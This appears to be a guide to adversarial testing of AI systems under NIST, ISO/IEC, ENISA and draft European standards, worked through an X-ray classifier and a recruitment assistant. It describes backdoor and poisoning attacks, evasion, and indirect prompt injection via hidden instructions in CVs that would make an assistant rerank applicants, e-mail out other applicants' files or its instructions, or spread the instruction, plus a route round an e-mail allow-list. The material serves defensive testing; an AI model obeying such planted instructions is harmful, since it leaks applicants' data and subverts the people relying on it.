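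ISO/IEC 27090 covers at least a dozen threats, with about a page on each, according to an outline on a website about information security standards (IsecT, 2026). The threats include data and model poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model theft and prompt injection. Each page has to describe an attack, its consequences and its remedies, which leaves little room for a test procedure. Annex A may be more useful to a tester because it links attacks to stages of the life cycle and to the assets they threaten. A tester can start with an asset, such as the training scans, and look up which attacks threaten it.

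The two catalogues differ most over misuse. Vassilev and colleagues include people who use a system to produce forbidden content, while IsecT reports that ISO/IEC 27090 covers threats to the system's owner and leaves out harm to third parties. IsecT also criticises the standard for largely ignoring accidents and insiders. For the X-ray classifier, a dishonest employee of the provider could be more dangerous than any clinic, so the tester would have to add that person to the list of attackers.

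Article 15(5) of the AI Act has a shorter list than either catalogue, but one item, "model flaws", has no counterpart in the NIST taxonomy (Vassilev et al.), which excludes design and implementation flaws that cause failures without an attacker.

The same attack can also have different names. For example, an attacker might plant a false document in a database that a language model retrieves text from. Vassilev and colleagues class this as indirect prompt injection, while prEN 18282 counts tampering with retrieved data as data poisoning. A tester who compares only the names could test this attack twice or miss it.

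The table shows how far each document goes on the four-level scale. At level 1 the document names the attack, at level 2 it requires a test, at level 3 it prescribes the procedure, and at level 4 it sets a pass mark. A dash means the document does not cover the attack. Brackets mean it covers the attack only through a general rule or a broader category.

| Attack class | NIST AI 100-2 | ISO/IEC 27090 | AI Act, Article 15(5), with the duty to test in Article 9 | prEN 18282 (minimum level, from headings and definitions) | ENISA's AI reports, 2020–2023 |
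|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Model poisoning | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Confidentiality attacks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | (2) | 1 | — |
| Misuse by the system's own users | 1 | — | — | (1) | — |
| Model flaws | — | — | 2 | (2) | (1) |

A provider in Europe will probably use the NIST or ISO/IEC catalogue to decide what the Act's short list means for its own system.

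### A list for the X-ray classifier

The list depends on how the provider built the classifier and who uses it. Assume the provider downloaded a publicly available image network and trained it further on scans from several clinics. The provider's own radiologists labelled the scans. An insurer runs the classifier on images that clinics send with their claims, and the clinics learn only whether it found a tumour.

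The tester starts with the 15 identifiers for predictive AI and can cross out ten:

- **Model poisoning for availability or integrity (.011, .026).** Most of these attacks target federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model and send in their updates. This provider trains the model itself.
- **Data poisoning and clean-label poisoning (.013, .012).** Poisoning that makes the whole model worse usually shows up in ordinary accuracy tests, which the provider has to run anyway. "Clean-label" means that the attacker cannot choose the labels.
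- **Energy-latency attacks (.014).** These make a model slow or wasteful. An insurance claim can wait a few seconds.
- **Ordinary backdoors (.023).** The attacker has to choose the labels of the poisoned scans, and here the radiologists do that.
- **Targeted poisoning (.024).** The attacker has to pick the target image before training. A clinic cannot know what a future patient's X-ray will look like.
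- **Model extraction (.031).** Extraction is often a step towards a white-box attack. The list already includes white-box evasion, which assumes that the attacker has the model.
- **Reconstruction of training data (.032).** The strongest published attacks need the model's parameters or nearly all of the other training records.
- **Property inference (.034).** This reveals general facts about the training data, such as the proportion of women. In this case such facts are not sensitive.

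Five attacks remain:

1. **Black-box evasion (.025).** A clinic alters an image using only the classifier's answers, or transfers an attack from a substitute. Because the original network is public, the clinic can build its substitute from the same network.
2. **White-box evasion (.022).** This is the worst case, in which the parameters have leaked.
3. **Clean-label backdoor (.021).** A backdoor attacker needs access both to the training data and to later inputs. A clinic that supplies scans for training and then submits claims has both. It could put a faint mark on its tumour scans, wait for the radiologists to label them correctly, and later put the same mark on healthy ones.
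4. **A poisoned pre-trained network (.051).** Whoever published the original network may have hidden a backdoor in it.
5. **Membership inference (.033).** Someone could find out whether a particular patient's scan was in the training data, and so learn that the patient had attended one of the clinics.

Working through the attackers' capabilities shows that the same clinic can both supply data and send claims. The backdoor is easy to miss without this step, because the clinics that supply data and those that send claims seem to be separate groups.

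### A list for the recruitment assistant

In this example, the provider uses another company's language model over the internet and has not trained it further. The provider has written hidden instructions that contain the criteria for ranking applicants. Recruiters type requests, applicants only send documents, and the assistant can send e-mails on its own.

There are 13 identifiers for generative AI, five of which concern tampering with training or with the model (.013, .023, .024, .037 and .051). The tester can leave these five out of the tests, but the provider should still ask the model's developer what checks it has made for them, because the provider has no access to the training data and a backdoor can survive later safety training.

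The list can also omit membership inference (.033) and extraction of training data (.038), because the developer's training data does not include these applicants' files. An attack that tricks the recruiter into revealing information (.036) is possible, but a hidden instruction can reach the same files more directly through e-mail. Instructions that only block or slow the assistant (.016 and .017, the two missing from the index) do little damage, since the recruiter would notice and could read the CVs without it.

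The tester also has to add an attack from the predictive AI half, because the assistant ranks people. Filling a CV with keywords from the advertisement involves no instruction, so it counts as black-box evasion. A tester who looked only at generative AI attacks would miss it.

The final list again has five entries:

1. **A hidden instruction that changes the ranking (.015 and .027).** The first identifier covers indirect prompt injection and the second covers the misaligned output.
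2. **A hidden instruction that sends out information (.015, .035 and .039).** The attacker may want other applicants' CVs or the assistant's own instructions. The instructions can be surprisingly easy to obtain: in one experiment that Vassilev and colleagues cite, a small set of fixed questions extracted more than 60% of hidden prompts for certain combinations of models and datasets.
3. **A hidden instruction that spreads (.015).** The CV tells the assistant to e-mail the same instruction to other people, whose own assistants may then read and follow it.
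4. **Misuse by a recruiter (.018).** A recruiter persuades the assistant to screen out older applicants although the provider has forbidden this.
5. **Wording chosen to raise the ranking (.025).** The CV contains no instruction at all.

Three of these entries share the identifier .015, but they need separate tests because an assistant that refuses to send e-mails to strangers may still rank the wrong applicant first.

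### Where competent testers would disagree

Another tester could follow the same steps and produce a different list. Reconstruction of training data came off the classifier's list partly because it needs the model's parameters, but white-box evasion stayed on even though it needs them too. One could argue that a white-box test finds the worst case for evasion with little work, whereas reconstruction takes a lot. But a tester who cares most about patients' privacy could reasonably object that if the parameters can leak, an attacker could use them for either attack.

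Testers may also disagree about what counts as success for an attacker. The insurer worries about false tumours, because it pays for them. A tester used to medical devices would also look for attacks that hide real tumours, even if nobody would obviously profit from them. Both kinds of attack are evasion and have the same identifiers, so two testers could write identical lists and run different tests.

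Third, testers can disagree about how detailed the list should be. An attacker can hide an instruction in a CV in white text, encode it, or put part of it on a web page that the CV directs the assistant to. One tester might write "indirect prompt injection" and try a single version, while another might list all three. The taxonomy describes these techniques but does not specify how many are enough.

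Identifiers make some of these disagreements visible but cannot settle them. If .032 is on one list and not on another, an assessor can ask about the difference.

### What the taxonomy leaves out

The NIST taxonomy does not estimate how likely each attack is. Its length partly reflects what researchers find interesting. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,354 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024. Real attackers often do something simpler, like those who cropped and blurred phishing pages. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition, in which people wore masks, used deepfakes or showed pictures of someone else. A dishonest clinic could submit another patient's X-ray with a real tumour in it. The fraud would succeed even though the classifier read the image correctly, so testing pixel changes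 would not reveal the problem.

Documented poisoning attacks are rarer. Vassilev and colleagues mention attacks on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal, all of which kept learning from what users sent them. Poisoning is therefore more likely for a classifier that its provider regularly retrains on new scans than for one trained only once.

A query count or a percentage doesn't show whether a particular attacker could carry out an attack. A black-box attack that needs 1,000 queries would take 50 weeks for a clinic that submits 20 X-rays a week, while an attack transferred from a substitute model might need no queries to the target. According to Vassilev, poisoning about 0.001% of the training data can be enough to cause failures. For a model trained on 11 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), that would be 110 million tokens. An attacker might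 poison that many by buying expired web domains from which developers collect data, but would be unlikely to write them all by hand.

Vassilev and colleagues say little about combined attacks. They note some connections, for instance that membership inference can help an attacker extract training data, but the index lists attacks one at a time. In a combined attack, an applicant could make the assistant e-mail its ranking criteria, then apply again under another name with a CV written to match them. Five attacks form 20 ordered pairs, so a tester will usually have to choose a few plausible sequences.

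The largest gap concerns agents, programs that let a language model choose actions, carry them out and feed the results back to the model. The recruitment assistant is an agent because it can decide to send an e-mail. The 2025 edition has a two-paragraph section on the security of agents, describes research on it as at an early stage, and gives agents no identifiers of their own. It sorts attacks by what the attacker controls, but the damage also depends on what the agent can do. The same line of white text produces a bad ranking if the assistant can only rank applicants, and a data leak if it can send e-mail. If the provider later connects the assistant to the company's calendar or payroll, the list of attacks may stay the same while the possible harm grows. The tester therefore also needs a list of every tool the agent can use and the worst thing it could do with each.

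## Link each attack to a control

A tester needs to know which safeguard is supposed to stop each attack on the list, because the test has to include that safeguard. Standards bodies call these safeguards controls. A control can be technical, such as a filter on incoming files, or organisational, such as a rule about who may change the training data. ENISA and NIST have both drawn up tables that match attacks to controls, but the tables help much more with choosing a control than with testing it.

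### ENISA's map from threats to controls

ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) draws on more than 200 documents and sets out 37 controls, of which 11 are organisational, 10 are ordinary technical measures and 16 are specific to machine learning. ENISA took examples of the ordinary measures from the ISO/IEC 27001 family of information security standards and from NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. The ordinary measures belong in the list because an attacker who can log in to the provider's server and copy the X-ray classifier has everything needed for a white-box attack.

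An annex links each threat to the vulnerabilities that make it possible, and each vulnerability to a control. A model is vulnerable to evasion if its developers never trained it on adversarial examples, and the control is to add some to the training data. A model is also vulnerable if it is widely known, because attackers can study it, and the controls include choosing a type of model to which adversarial examples transfer less easily. The X-ray classifier's provider started from a public network, so the classifier has this second vulnerability even if the provider trains it on adversarial examples.

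Another annex gives examples of how to implement the controls. For training on adversarial examples, it names five techniques and cites research papers but gives no perturbation budget. It gives no examples for two of the controls. One of these, ensuring that the model is "sufficiently resilient to the environment in which it will operate", is the closest of the 37 controls to robustness in general, but an assessor could not check it as worded.

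Testers should check individual rows critically. For models whose outputs reveal too much and could leak data, one row lists awareness training for staff, although other rows list the more obvious control, reducing the outputs. The annex also suggests defensive distillation against evasion. This method trains a second network on the probabilities a first one outputs, and Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had broken it in a paper published in 2017. ENISA does warn that adaptive attackers may bypass some controls.

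Some controls also work against each other. ENISA recommends explainable models, but notes that making decisions easier to understand can also make adversarial examples easier to build. It also recommends telling users only the predicted class, not the probability. The clinics in the X-ray example already learn only whether the classifier found a tumour, but ENISA adds that research has often shown that minimal information is enough for an attack. The tester should therefore keep black-box evasion on the list and run the attack with this control in place.

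Several of the controls involve testing:

- Before a system goes into production, the organisation carries out security checks such as an audit or a penetration test, which is an authorised attempt to break in.
- Before production and regularly afterwards, it checks the finished model for poisoning. One suggested method, STRIP, disturbs the inputs and observes how random the predictions become. An image that contains a backdoor trigger tends to keep the same label however much the tester disturbs it. ENISA cautions that the method can be too slow for large datasets.
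- Throughout the system's life, the organisation looks out for new attacks and reassesses its security. ENISA's example is a regular audit followed by an action plan.

None of this specifies how strong the attacks should be or what "regularly" means. A provider could check the classifier for poisoning once a month or once every three years.

ENISA asks for a record of the choices made during the project, the system's architecture, configuration and maintenance, and the assumptions about how people will use the model. The organisation should update this record when the system changes. ENISA's list doesn't include test results, but the assumptions help a tester define the threat model. If the record says that clinics see only a yes or no, and the insurer later decides to show them the classifier's probabilities, a tester can tell from the record that the old black-box test is out of date.

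In its conclusion, ENISA acknowledges that these machine-learning controls are generally not evaluated in a standardised way. It calls for common benchmarks, and for their enforcement, so that organisations use the methods that perform best.

### The gaps ENISA found in 2023

In their ENISA survey of standards, Bezombes and colleagues argue that AI is essentially software, so general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 and the quality management standard ISO/IEC 9001 can cover some of the risk. Organisations would need guidance on applying these standards to AI, and the right measures would still depend on the system. Bezombes and colleagues also warn that research on some aspects of AI security may be too immature for full standardisation.

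Besides the lack of robustness metrics, the survey notes that existing standards do not seem to address the traceability of data and AI components. If the provider of the X-ray classifier suspects that one clinic has planted a clean-label backdoor but has no record of which scans came from that clinic, it cannot remove them, retrain the classifier and compare the two versions.

The other gap, which Bezombes and colleagues identified, is a lack of standards for the competences and tools of the people who assess conformity. Without such standards, one assessor might notice that a provider attacked its classifier with a single small step per image and ask for a stronger attack, while another might accept the resulting 90% robust accuracy without question.

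Three months later ENISA published *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (Polemi and Praça, 2023), which organises security measures into three layers: the computer infrastructure that hosts the AI, the AI itself, and the sector in which it operates. For the X-ray classifier, the first layer includes the insurer's servers, the second includes altered images, and the third includes threats and rules specific to healthcare.

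The main document the framework calls for is a risk analysis, which lists the threats to every asset and gives each threat a risk level. Polemi and Praça warn that an evaluation against a fixed set of requirements can quickly become outdated. They want organisations to manage risks, and assessors to check conformity, throughout the system's life.

For ordinary IT products, evaluators can use ISO/IEC 15408 (the Common Criteria) with ISO/IEC 18045, which sets out the minimum actions in an evaluation. Polemi and Praça report that no evaluation methodologies were yet available for developing certification schemes for AI products. In 2023, an evaluator could therefore use an established method to assess the server running a classifier, but not the classifier itself.

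The two ENISA reports differ on the remedy. Polemi and Praça conclude that no new standards or laws are necessary, only targeted guidelines, good practices and tools for evaluation. Bezombes and colleagues found gaps in the standards. A good guideline could fill some of those gaps, such as by defining a robustness metric, and ENISA could update it faster than a committee could revise a standard. But following a guideline would not give the provider the presumption of conformity that comes with following a harmonised standard.

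Polemi and Praça also surveyed the national authorities responsible for AI or cybersecurity about how they monitor and enforce security requirements for AI, and found that the authorities' readiness was low. The survey predates the EU's adoption of the AI Act, so some authorities have probably improved since. However, slow appointments still contributed to the delay of the high-risk requirements in 2026.

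### What ENISA's advisers asked for

In June 2025 ENISA's advisory group, a panel of outside experts, recommended in a non-binding opinion that the agency do much more. The opinion, *On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity for AI* (Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), asks for a practical guide to securing AI systems and for baselines, meaning minimum sets of practices and controls, for different types of system, organisation and application. ENISA would define quantifiable metrics and provide benchmarks, evaluation tools and reporting templates to show whether a system meets its baseline.

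This programme would bring ENISA's guidance close to level 3, where a document prescribes the test procedure. Beltrán Pardo and colleagues suggest that the EU could also require a minimum result before a system enters the market, which would be level 4. They mention Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of cars, as a model for the body that might oversee the baselines.

The comparison with crash tests works better for the X-ray classifier than for the recruitment assistant. A testing body could attack every chest X-ray classifier with the same method on the same images, much as car testers crash different cars into the same barrier. Recruitment assistants have different tools and permissions, so an attack that causes a serious leak in one might be impossible in another. Attackers can also adapt to the design of a defence, unlike a crash barrier, which is the same for every car.

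ENISA does not appear to have published the guide. Its July 2026 recommendations for what it calls the frontier AI era (ENISA, 2026) aim to help national authorities and defenders face attacks at machine speed. They do not seem to cover testing AI systems.

Certification could also lead to common tests. The slide deck *AI and Cybersecurity* (Pascu, January 2025) announced an ENISA paper on certification strategies for AI and listed retraining and continuous learning among the challenges. A certificate applies to the version the evaluator examined, so a provider that retrains its classifier every month will soon have replaced the certified model.

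### NIST's frameworks

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework groups its desired outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The outcome closest to adversarial evaluation is Measure 2.7, under which an organisation evaluates and documents the security and resilience of its AI system. NIST's Playbook for the framework suggests running red-team exercises, recording their conditions and results, and measuring, for example, how long an attacker needs to bypass a safeguard. NIST says organisations can borrow "as many – or as few" of these suggestions as they like.

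Measure 2.7 has the content of a level 2 clause, since it covers both testing and recording, but it is voluntary. A provider could also achieve the outcome with very little work, for example by spending an afternoon trying to fool the recruitment assistant and writing a page of notes.

NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (IR 8596), released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* explains that the profile's tables follow the framework's six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Each table covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first of these areas directly concerns attacks on the X-ray classifier or the recruitment assistant.

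The draft also proposes a priority from 1 to 3 for each of the framework's detailed outcomes. This can help a provider decide what to do first, but testers cannot infer from a high priority how strong an attack to use. Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026) points out that the draft's considerations are recommendations, not requirements.

The draft may change considerably. NIST received more than 1,400 comments, according to its *Discussion Essay* (2026), and held three online working sessions in April and May 2026. The project's web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still gives the status as "Reviewing Comments" and lists no second draft. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term federal agencies must use in place of "Artificial Intelligence" under an executive order of 29 September 2026.

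### The SP 800-53 overlays

NIST's most detailed work on linking attacks to controls is a planned series of overlays for SP 800-53, its catalogue of controls. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to a particular kind of system. In January, NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline of the first two reports, IR 8605 on the general method and IR 8605A on predictive AI. Later reports will cover generative AI (8605B), AI developers (8605C) and agents (8605D). For each control it works out, the outline lists the NIST taxonomy identifiers of the attacks that the control addresses, so a tester can start from a list of attacks and look up the controls.

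The project is behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, it moved the target for IR 8605 and IR 8605A to the third quarter of that fiscal year, which ended on 30 June 2026. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, was last updated on 20 October 2026 and lists no draft of either report. NIST changed the project's name from COSAiS to COSIS that day to comply with the executive order. Older documents keep the old name, so it helps to search for both when looking for a draft. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

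The outline describes 11 controls in detail and lists nearly 50 more that NIST may add, including penetration testing. For each of the five attacks left on the X-ray classifier's list, the table below gives examples of matching controls from ENISA's 2021 report and the controls in NIST's outline that cite the attack.

| Attack on the classifier | Examples from ENISA's 37 controls | Worked-out controls in NIST's outline that cite the attack |
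|---|---|---|
| Black-box evasion (.025) | Modify inputs; choose a model to which attacks transfer less easily | None |
| White-box evasion (.022) | Add adversarial examples to the training data; reveal less about the model | CM-04, SA-11(02), SA-15(01), SA-15(08) |
| Clean-label backdoor (.021) | Remove suspicious training samples; check the finished model for poisoning | None |
| Poisoned pre-trained network (.051) | Use reliable sources; check the finished model for poisoning | SA-11(02) |
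| Membership inference (.033) | Use differential privacy; reveal less in the outputs | SC-07(10) |

The last column is empty for the two attacks that a clinic could carry out without stealing the model. NIST may fill these entries when it adds more controls. Some existing controls would also work if a tester applied them more broadly. For example, a threat analysis that covers white-box evasion can easily include black-box evasion. But a tester who searched the outline only by identifier would find no control for either attack.

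### Test frequency and quality metrics

Three controls in the outline come closest to telling an organisation when to test, what to analyse and what result to require.

The catalogue leaves the scanning frequency in RA-05, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning, blank for each organisation to fill in. NIST recommends scanning when the system is deployed, after significant changes to the AI model or its pipeline (the chain of steps that prepares data and trains the model), and at "organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment". RA-05 is the only one of the 11 worked-out controls for which the outline suggests how to fill in a blank.

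Even so, two providers could follow RA-05 very differently. Suppose both retrain their X-ray classifiers every month for three years. The first treats every retraining as a significant change, so it tests at deployment and 36 times afterwards. The second decides that routine retraining is not significant and chooses a yearly interval, so it tests at deployment and three times afterwards. The outline does not define "significant", and both providers can cite a risk assessment to support their choice.

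Whether RA-05 covers evasion tests at all is also doubtful. The outline links it to targeted poisoning (.024) and model poisoning (.026), both of which the classifier's tester had crossed off the list. NIST's explanation is mainly about components such as machine-learning frameworks and software libraries. A scanner can detect a known security hole in a library, but it will not detect that a faint pattern causes the classifier to report a tumour wrongly. A tester can reasonably use RA-05's schedule for adversarial tests, but should record this as their own decision.

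Under SA-11(02), Threat Modeling and Vulnerability Analyses, NIST wants developers to update their understanding of threats from development to deployment, and to track vulnerabilities in the model, datasets and tools. This control is the best match for the classifier because it covers both white-box evasion and a poisoned component from a supplier. The same methods are meant to apply whether the organisation or an outside vendor developed the system. That could be difficult for the X-ray provider, because whoever published the original network for free has no obligation to supply a threat analysis.

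The SP 800-53 catalogue requires the organisation to set four parameters for SA-11(02): the background information to use, the tools and methods, the breadth and depth of the analysis, and the acceptance criteria for the evidence. The outline contains no suggested values for these, so a developer could satisfy the control with anything from a two-hour meeting about possible attackers to several weeks of white-box attacks.

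SA-15(01), Quality Metrics, is the closest thing to a pass mark. NIST suggests that the metrics can serve as benchmarks for resilience against known types of attack, and does not expect an organisation to deploy a model that does not meet them. The metrics are "organization-defined", so the X-ray provider could require a robust accuracy of 80%, or of 10%, or choose a metric that measures only the reliability of the training data.

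These blanks are deliberate, because SP 800-53 has to serve systems from payroll software to military networks, and no single test interval would suit them all. Once the organisation has filled in a blank, an assessor can check whether it does what it wrote. A provider that writes "every six months" and then tests once a year has failed to follow its own control. However, the organisation that chooses the interval and the metric also pays for the tests and wants to release the product, which gives it a reason to choose lenient ones. An assessor can challenge a lenient choice by questioning the risk assessment behind it, but the outline gives no figure to compare it with.

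### From a hidden instruction to a test

Attacks on the recruitment assistant are harder to match with a control than attacks on the classifier. For example, a CV might contain a hidden instruction to e-mail the other applicants' CVs to an outside address. The NIST taxonomy covers this attack under indirect prompt injection (.015) and two related identifiers, so it is easy to identify but hard to match with a control.

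ENISA's 2021 annex has no row for prompt injection, which became widely known only in 2022, although the report lists the language model GPT-3 among its 40 common algorithms. The closest row covers inputs that the attacker fully controls. The control listed there is to modify those inputs, for example by adding random noise. Noise might disrupt a carefully altered X-ray, but enough noise to destroy a plain English instruction in a CV would probably also destroy the applicant's work history.

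NIST's outline covers only predictive AI. One of its two use cases is a system that scans CVs, predicts which candidates will succeed and automates the initial screening. Such a system turns a CV into a score, so instructions in a CV cannot make it send an e-mail. The tester instead needs the overlays for generative AI and agents, and NIST has listed no drafts of those.

Some controls for predictive AI can still help. Under SI-03(08), Detect Unauthorized Commands, NIST recommends checking incoming data for system commands, much as software detects SQL injection, an attack that enters database commands into a website form. But database commands follow a strict grammar, so a program can separate them from data, while an instruction in a CV can take any form. For example, "Forward all applications to the hiring manager" could be an attack or an applicant's description of a procedure from a previous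 job.

A better choice is SC-07(10), Prevent Exfiltration, because blocking outgoing information can work even after the model has followed the attacker's instructions. NIST describes this control in terms of information about the model and its training data, so the tester has to extend it to applicants' files. It works well with AC-06, Least Privilege, which gives each user or program only the access it needs. NIST explicitly applies AC-06 to AI agents. The provider could, for example, allow the assistant to send e-mail only to the recruiters and applicants.

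The tester can now design a test with these controls switched on. For example, the tester could put hidden instructions in 100 CVs, ask the assistant to rank the applicants, and count how many forbidden e-mails it tries to send and how many get out. Suppose the assistant tries to send one in 30 cases and the controls block all 30. No data has leaked, but the model still followed the hidden instruction 30% of the time. The controls that blocked the e-mails would not stop a hidden instruction to change the ranking.

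The tester should also look for a way around the controls. Here the attacker is an applicant, so their address is on the approved list, and an instruction to send the other CVs to that address would get through. The provider would then have to restrict what the assistant can attach as well as whom it can write to, and the tester would have to repeat the test.

ENISA and NIST provide little of this detail. The taxonomy names the attack and the outline includes controls that a tester can adapt, but the tester must decide how many CVs to use, how to word the instructions and how many leaks are acceptable. RA-05 suggests when to repeat the test, including after a significant change to the model. If the language model's supplier updates it without telling the provider, the provider won't know that a new test is due. Their agreement should therefore require the supplier to give advance notice of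 updates.

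## Plan the tests under the draft European standards

prEN 18282, the draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, has a whole clause on testing, unlike ENISA's and NIST's tables of controls. CEN-CENELEC drafted the standard to support Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which covers deliberate attacks. A table in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) instead links it to Article 15(4), which covers accidents.

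The national standards bodies sell the full text. A free sample contains the contents list, the introduction, the scope and most of the definitions, but not clauses 5 to 12, which hold the requirements. Readers of the sample can see which subjects the requirements cover and how many pages each takes, but not how strict they are.

### From circumstances to documentation

Clause 5 sets out an overall framework, and the next seven clauses take the provider through a sequence of steps. For the X-ray classifier, the sequence might go like this:

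1. **Circumstances (clause 6).** The insurer runs the classifier. Clinics submit images and learn only whether it found a tumour.
2. **Vulnerabilities (clause 7).** The provider built the classifier from a public network, so outsiders can obtain a close relative of it.
3. **Threats (clause 8).** A clinic could train a substitute from the same network and use it to calculate how to alter an image.
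4. **Risks (clause 9).** The provider estimates how likely this is and how much damage it would do, and decides whether to accept the risk.
5. **Measures (clause 10).** The provider adds adversarial examples to the training data.
6. **Testing (clause 11).** A tester builds a substitute and attacks the retrained classifier with it.
7. **Documentation (clause 12).** The provider records all of this.

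A mistake in an early step affects the tests. If the provider writes in step 1 that only the insurer's staff can submit images, it has no reason to test for dishonest clinics in step 6. An assessor who reads only the test results won't notice that this test is missing.

Step 4 depends on what the provider counts as damage. The draft defines a cybersecurity risk in terms of "loss or disruption", while its general definition of risk, taken from the AI Act, refers to harm. When a clinic makes the classifier report a false tumour, the insurer loses money and the patient may have an unnecessary operation. A provider that counted only the insurer's losses might rate the fraud as a minor risk and test for it lightly. The draft leaves overall risk management to the provider's general risk management process, for which CEN and CENELEC are preparing a separate standard, prEN 18228.

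The draft covers only AI-specific security, which is narrower than the original plan. *Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems*, the British standards body BSI's notice of the project, quotes a 2022 draft of the Commission's request that also asked for protection against attacks on the underlying IT infrastructure. Under the 2026 draft, testers would use an ordinary penetration test to find out whether a thief can copy the classifier's parameters from a server, and prEN 18282 to assess what the thief could then do with them. They need both answers to judge how likely a white-box attack is.

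### Five kinds of attack and five kinds of measure

Clause 10, on measures, runs to about 12 pages. It deals in turn with data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, the same five threats as Article 15(5). Under each it has separate headings for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. Against evasion of the X-ray classifier, the provider might choose these:

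- **Prevent:** train the classifier on adversarial examples.
- **Detect:** flag clinics that submit several nearly identical images.
- **Respond:** send a flagged image to a radiologist before the insurer pays.
- **Resolve:** retrain the classifier on the altered images that got through.
- **Control:** limit how much the insurer pays out on the classifier's word alone.

In prEN 18282, a "control" is a measure that limits or contains the consequences of an attack over time. This is narrower than in the NIST and ENISA documents, where the term means any safeguard, so a provider that copies its list of NIST controls under this heading will misplace most of them.

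Robust accuracy only shows how well prevention works, so the other measures need separate tests. Suppose a tester submits 200 altered X-rays of healthy patients, and the classifier wrongly finds tumours in 60. The detector flags 45 of those, and a radiologist corrects all 45. The classifier fails on 30% of the images, but the whole system fails on only 15, or 7.5%. The tester should report both figures, because the detector may perform much worse once clinics work out what triggers it.

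The draft also defines "model flaws", the vaguest item in Article 15(5), as weaknesses in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation that someone exploits to compromise the system. Configuration includes the hidden instructions given to a language model and the settings that connect it to other software. If the recruitment assistant has permission to e-mail any address, that permission could count as a flaw even though the language model itself works normally. A tester can check for such flaws by going through the settings one by one.

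One of the definitions adds the model deserialization attack to the classifier's list. In this attack, someone hides malicious code in a model file, and the code runs when a program loads the file. The X-ray provider downloaded its original network, so it should first open the file on an isolated computer and watch for attempts to start other programs or connect to the internet. A test that only looks for unusual classifications would miss this attack, because the classifier may label every X-ray correctly while the hidden code copies patients' files.

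The draft gives far less space to threats to generative models, less than a page in the CEN-CENELEC edition that the German standards body sells. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection, but it covers these threats under a single heading, without the five kinds of measure. The provider of the recruitment assistant will have to look elsewhere for most of its safeguards.

### What clause 11 covers

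The clause on testing is about three pages long, a quarter as long as the clause on measures. It begins with general requirements and "life cycle triggers", the events after which a provider has to test. The word "triggers" suggests that certain changes will require a new test even if none is scheduled. For the classifier, sensible triggers would include retraining, a new clinic that supplies scans, and a decision by the insurer to show clinics the classifier's probabilities.

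The first specific type of test checks resistance to poisoning. One way to run it on the classifier is to put a faint mark on some of the tumour scans from one clinic, train a copy of the classifier on them, and add the same mark to healthy scans. The tester counts how many healthy scans the copy labels as tumours. This measures whether the provider's safeguards would stop a future attack, but a separate check is needed to find out whether someone has already poisoned the current classifier. Each variation also requires another round of training, so a provider with a large model will not be able to try many.

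The section on adversarial testing is about one page long and has four headings: general requirements, identification of relevant attacks, test design and execution, and assumptions about what the attacker knows. Testers should probably start with the last, because what the attacker knows determines which attacks are relevant. For example, if clinics see only a yes or no from the classifier, there is no point in testing an attack that relies on its probabilities.

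In a page, the draft is more likely to tell providers to choose suitable attacks, design the tests and state their assumptions than to prescribe a procedure for each type of system. That would put it at level 2, with some elements of level 3. A page has room for several clauses like the imaginary two-sentence level 3 clause for the X-ray classifier, but high-risk systems also include software that ranks applicants and assesses creditworthiness, and each would need its own procedure.

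The clause next lists confidentiality tests and tests for exploitation of the model or algorithm, which seem to correspond to model flaws, and then "composite and red-team testing". Composite tests would cover the combined attacks that the NIST taxonomy largely leaves out. A composite test of the classifier might combine a clean-label backdoor with a small change to the pixels, since a clinic that supplies training scans can do both. The contents list does not show how many combinations a provider has to try or who should carry out the red teaming.

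Acceptance criteria come last. They share a page with four other headings, so they can hardly amount to more than a few paragraphs.

Clause 12 covers documentation. It has separate headings for the circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks, and another for technical measures and testing together. An assessor should therefore be able to trace each test back to the threat that prompted it. The final heading is for the instructions for use, where the provider could tell the insurer not to show clinics the classifier's probabilities.

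### "Objective criteria" with no normative references

According to its scope, prEN 18282 provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a security goal. Two assessors with the same test results should therefore reach the same decision about the classifier.

prEN 18282 has no normative references, which are other documents that a user must apply to conform to a standard. Standards often use such references to borrow test methods, so a provider that follows this draft does not have to use ISO/IEC 24029, the international series on the robustness of neural networks, or any other published method. The draft does borrow definitions from ISO/IEC 27090 and other standards, but those definitions contain no test methods.

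Any objective criteria must therefore be in the draft itself, which has little room for them. They may well apply to the provider's procedure. For example, the standard could require the provider to set a minimum robust accuracy before testing and to withhold the classifier if it scores lower. Two assessors could easily agree on whether the provider did so, but the provider would still choose the minimum, as with NIST's quality metrics.

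The sentence about objective criteria also appears in the proposal that BSI published for comment before the committee had written the standard's requirements, so it is better evidence of what the committee intended than of what it achieved.

The definition of an adversarial example has a similar gap. It refers to a "small perturbation" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour but does not specify a size, so the tester has to choose the perturbation budget. Covering part of an X-ray with a large black square is not a small perturbation, but the draft's broader definition of model evasion would still include this attack.

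### When a provider can use an alternative

The draft's introduction sets out four principles for applying it. Under Principle 3, a provider can use other measures when a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if it justifies those measures in the technical documentation.

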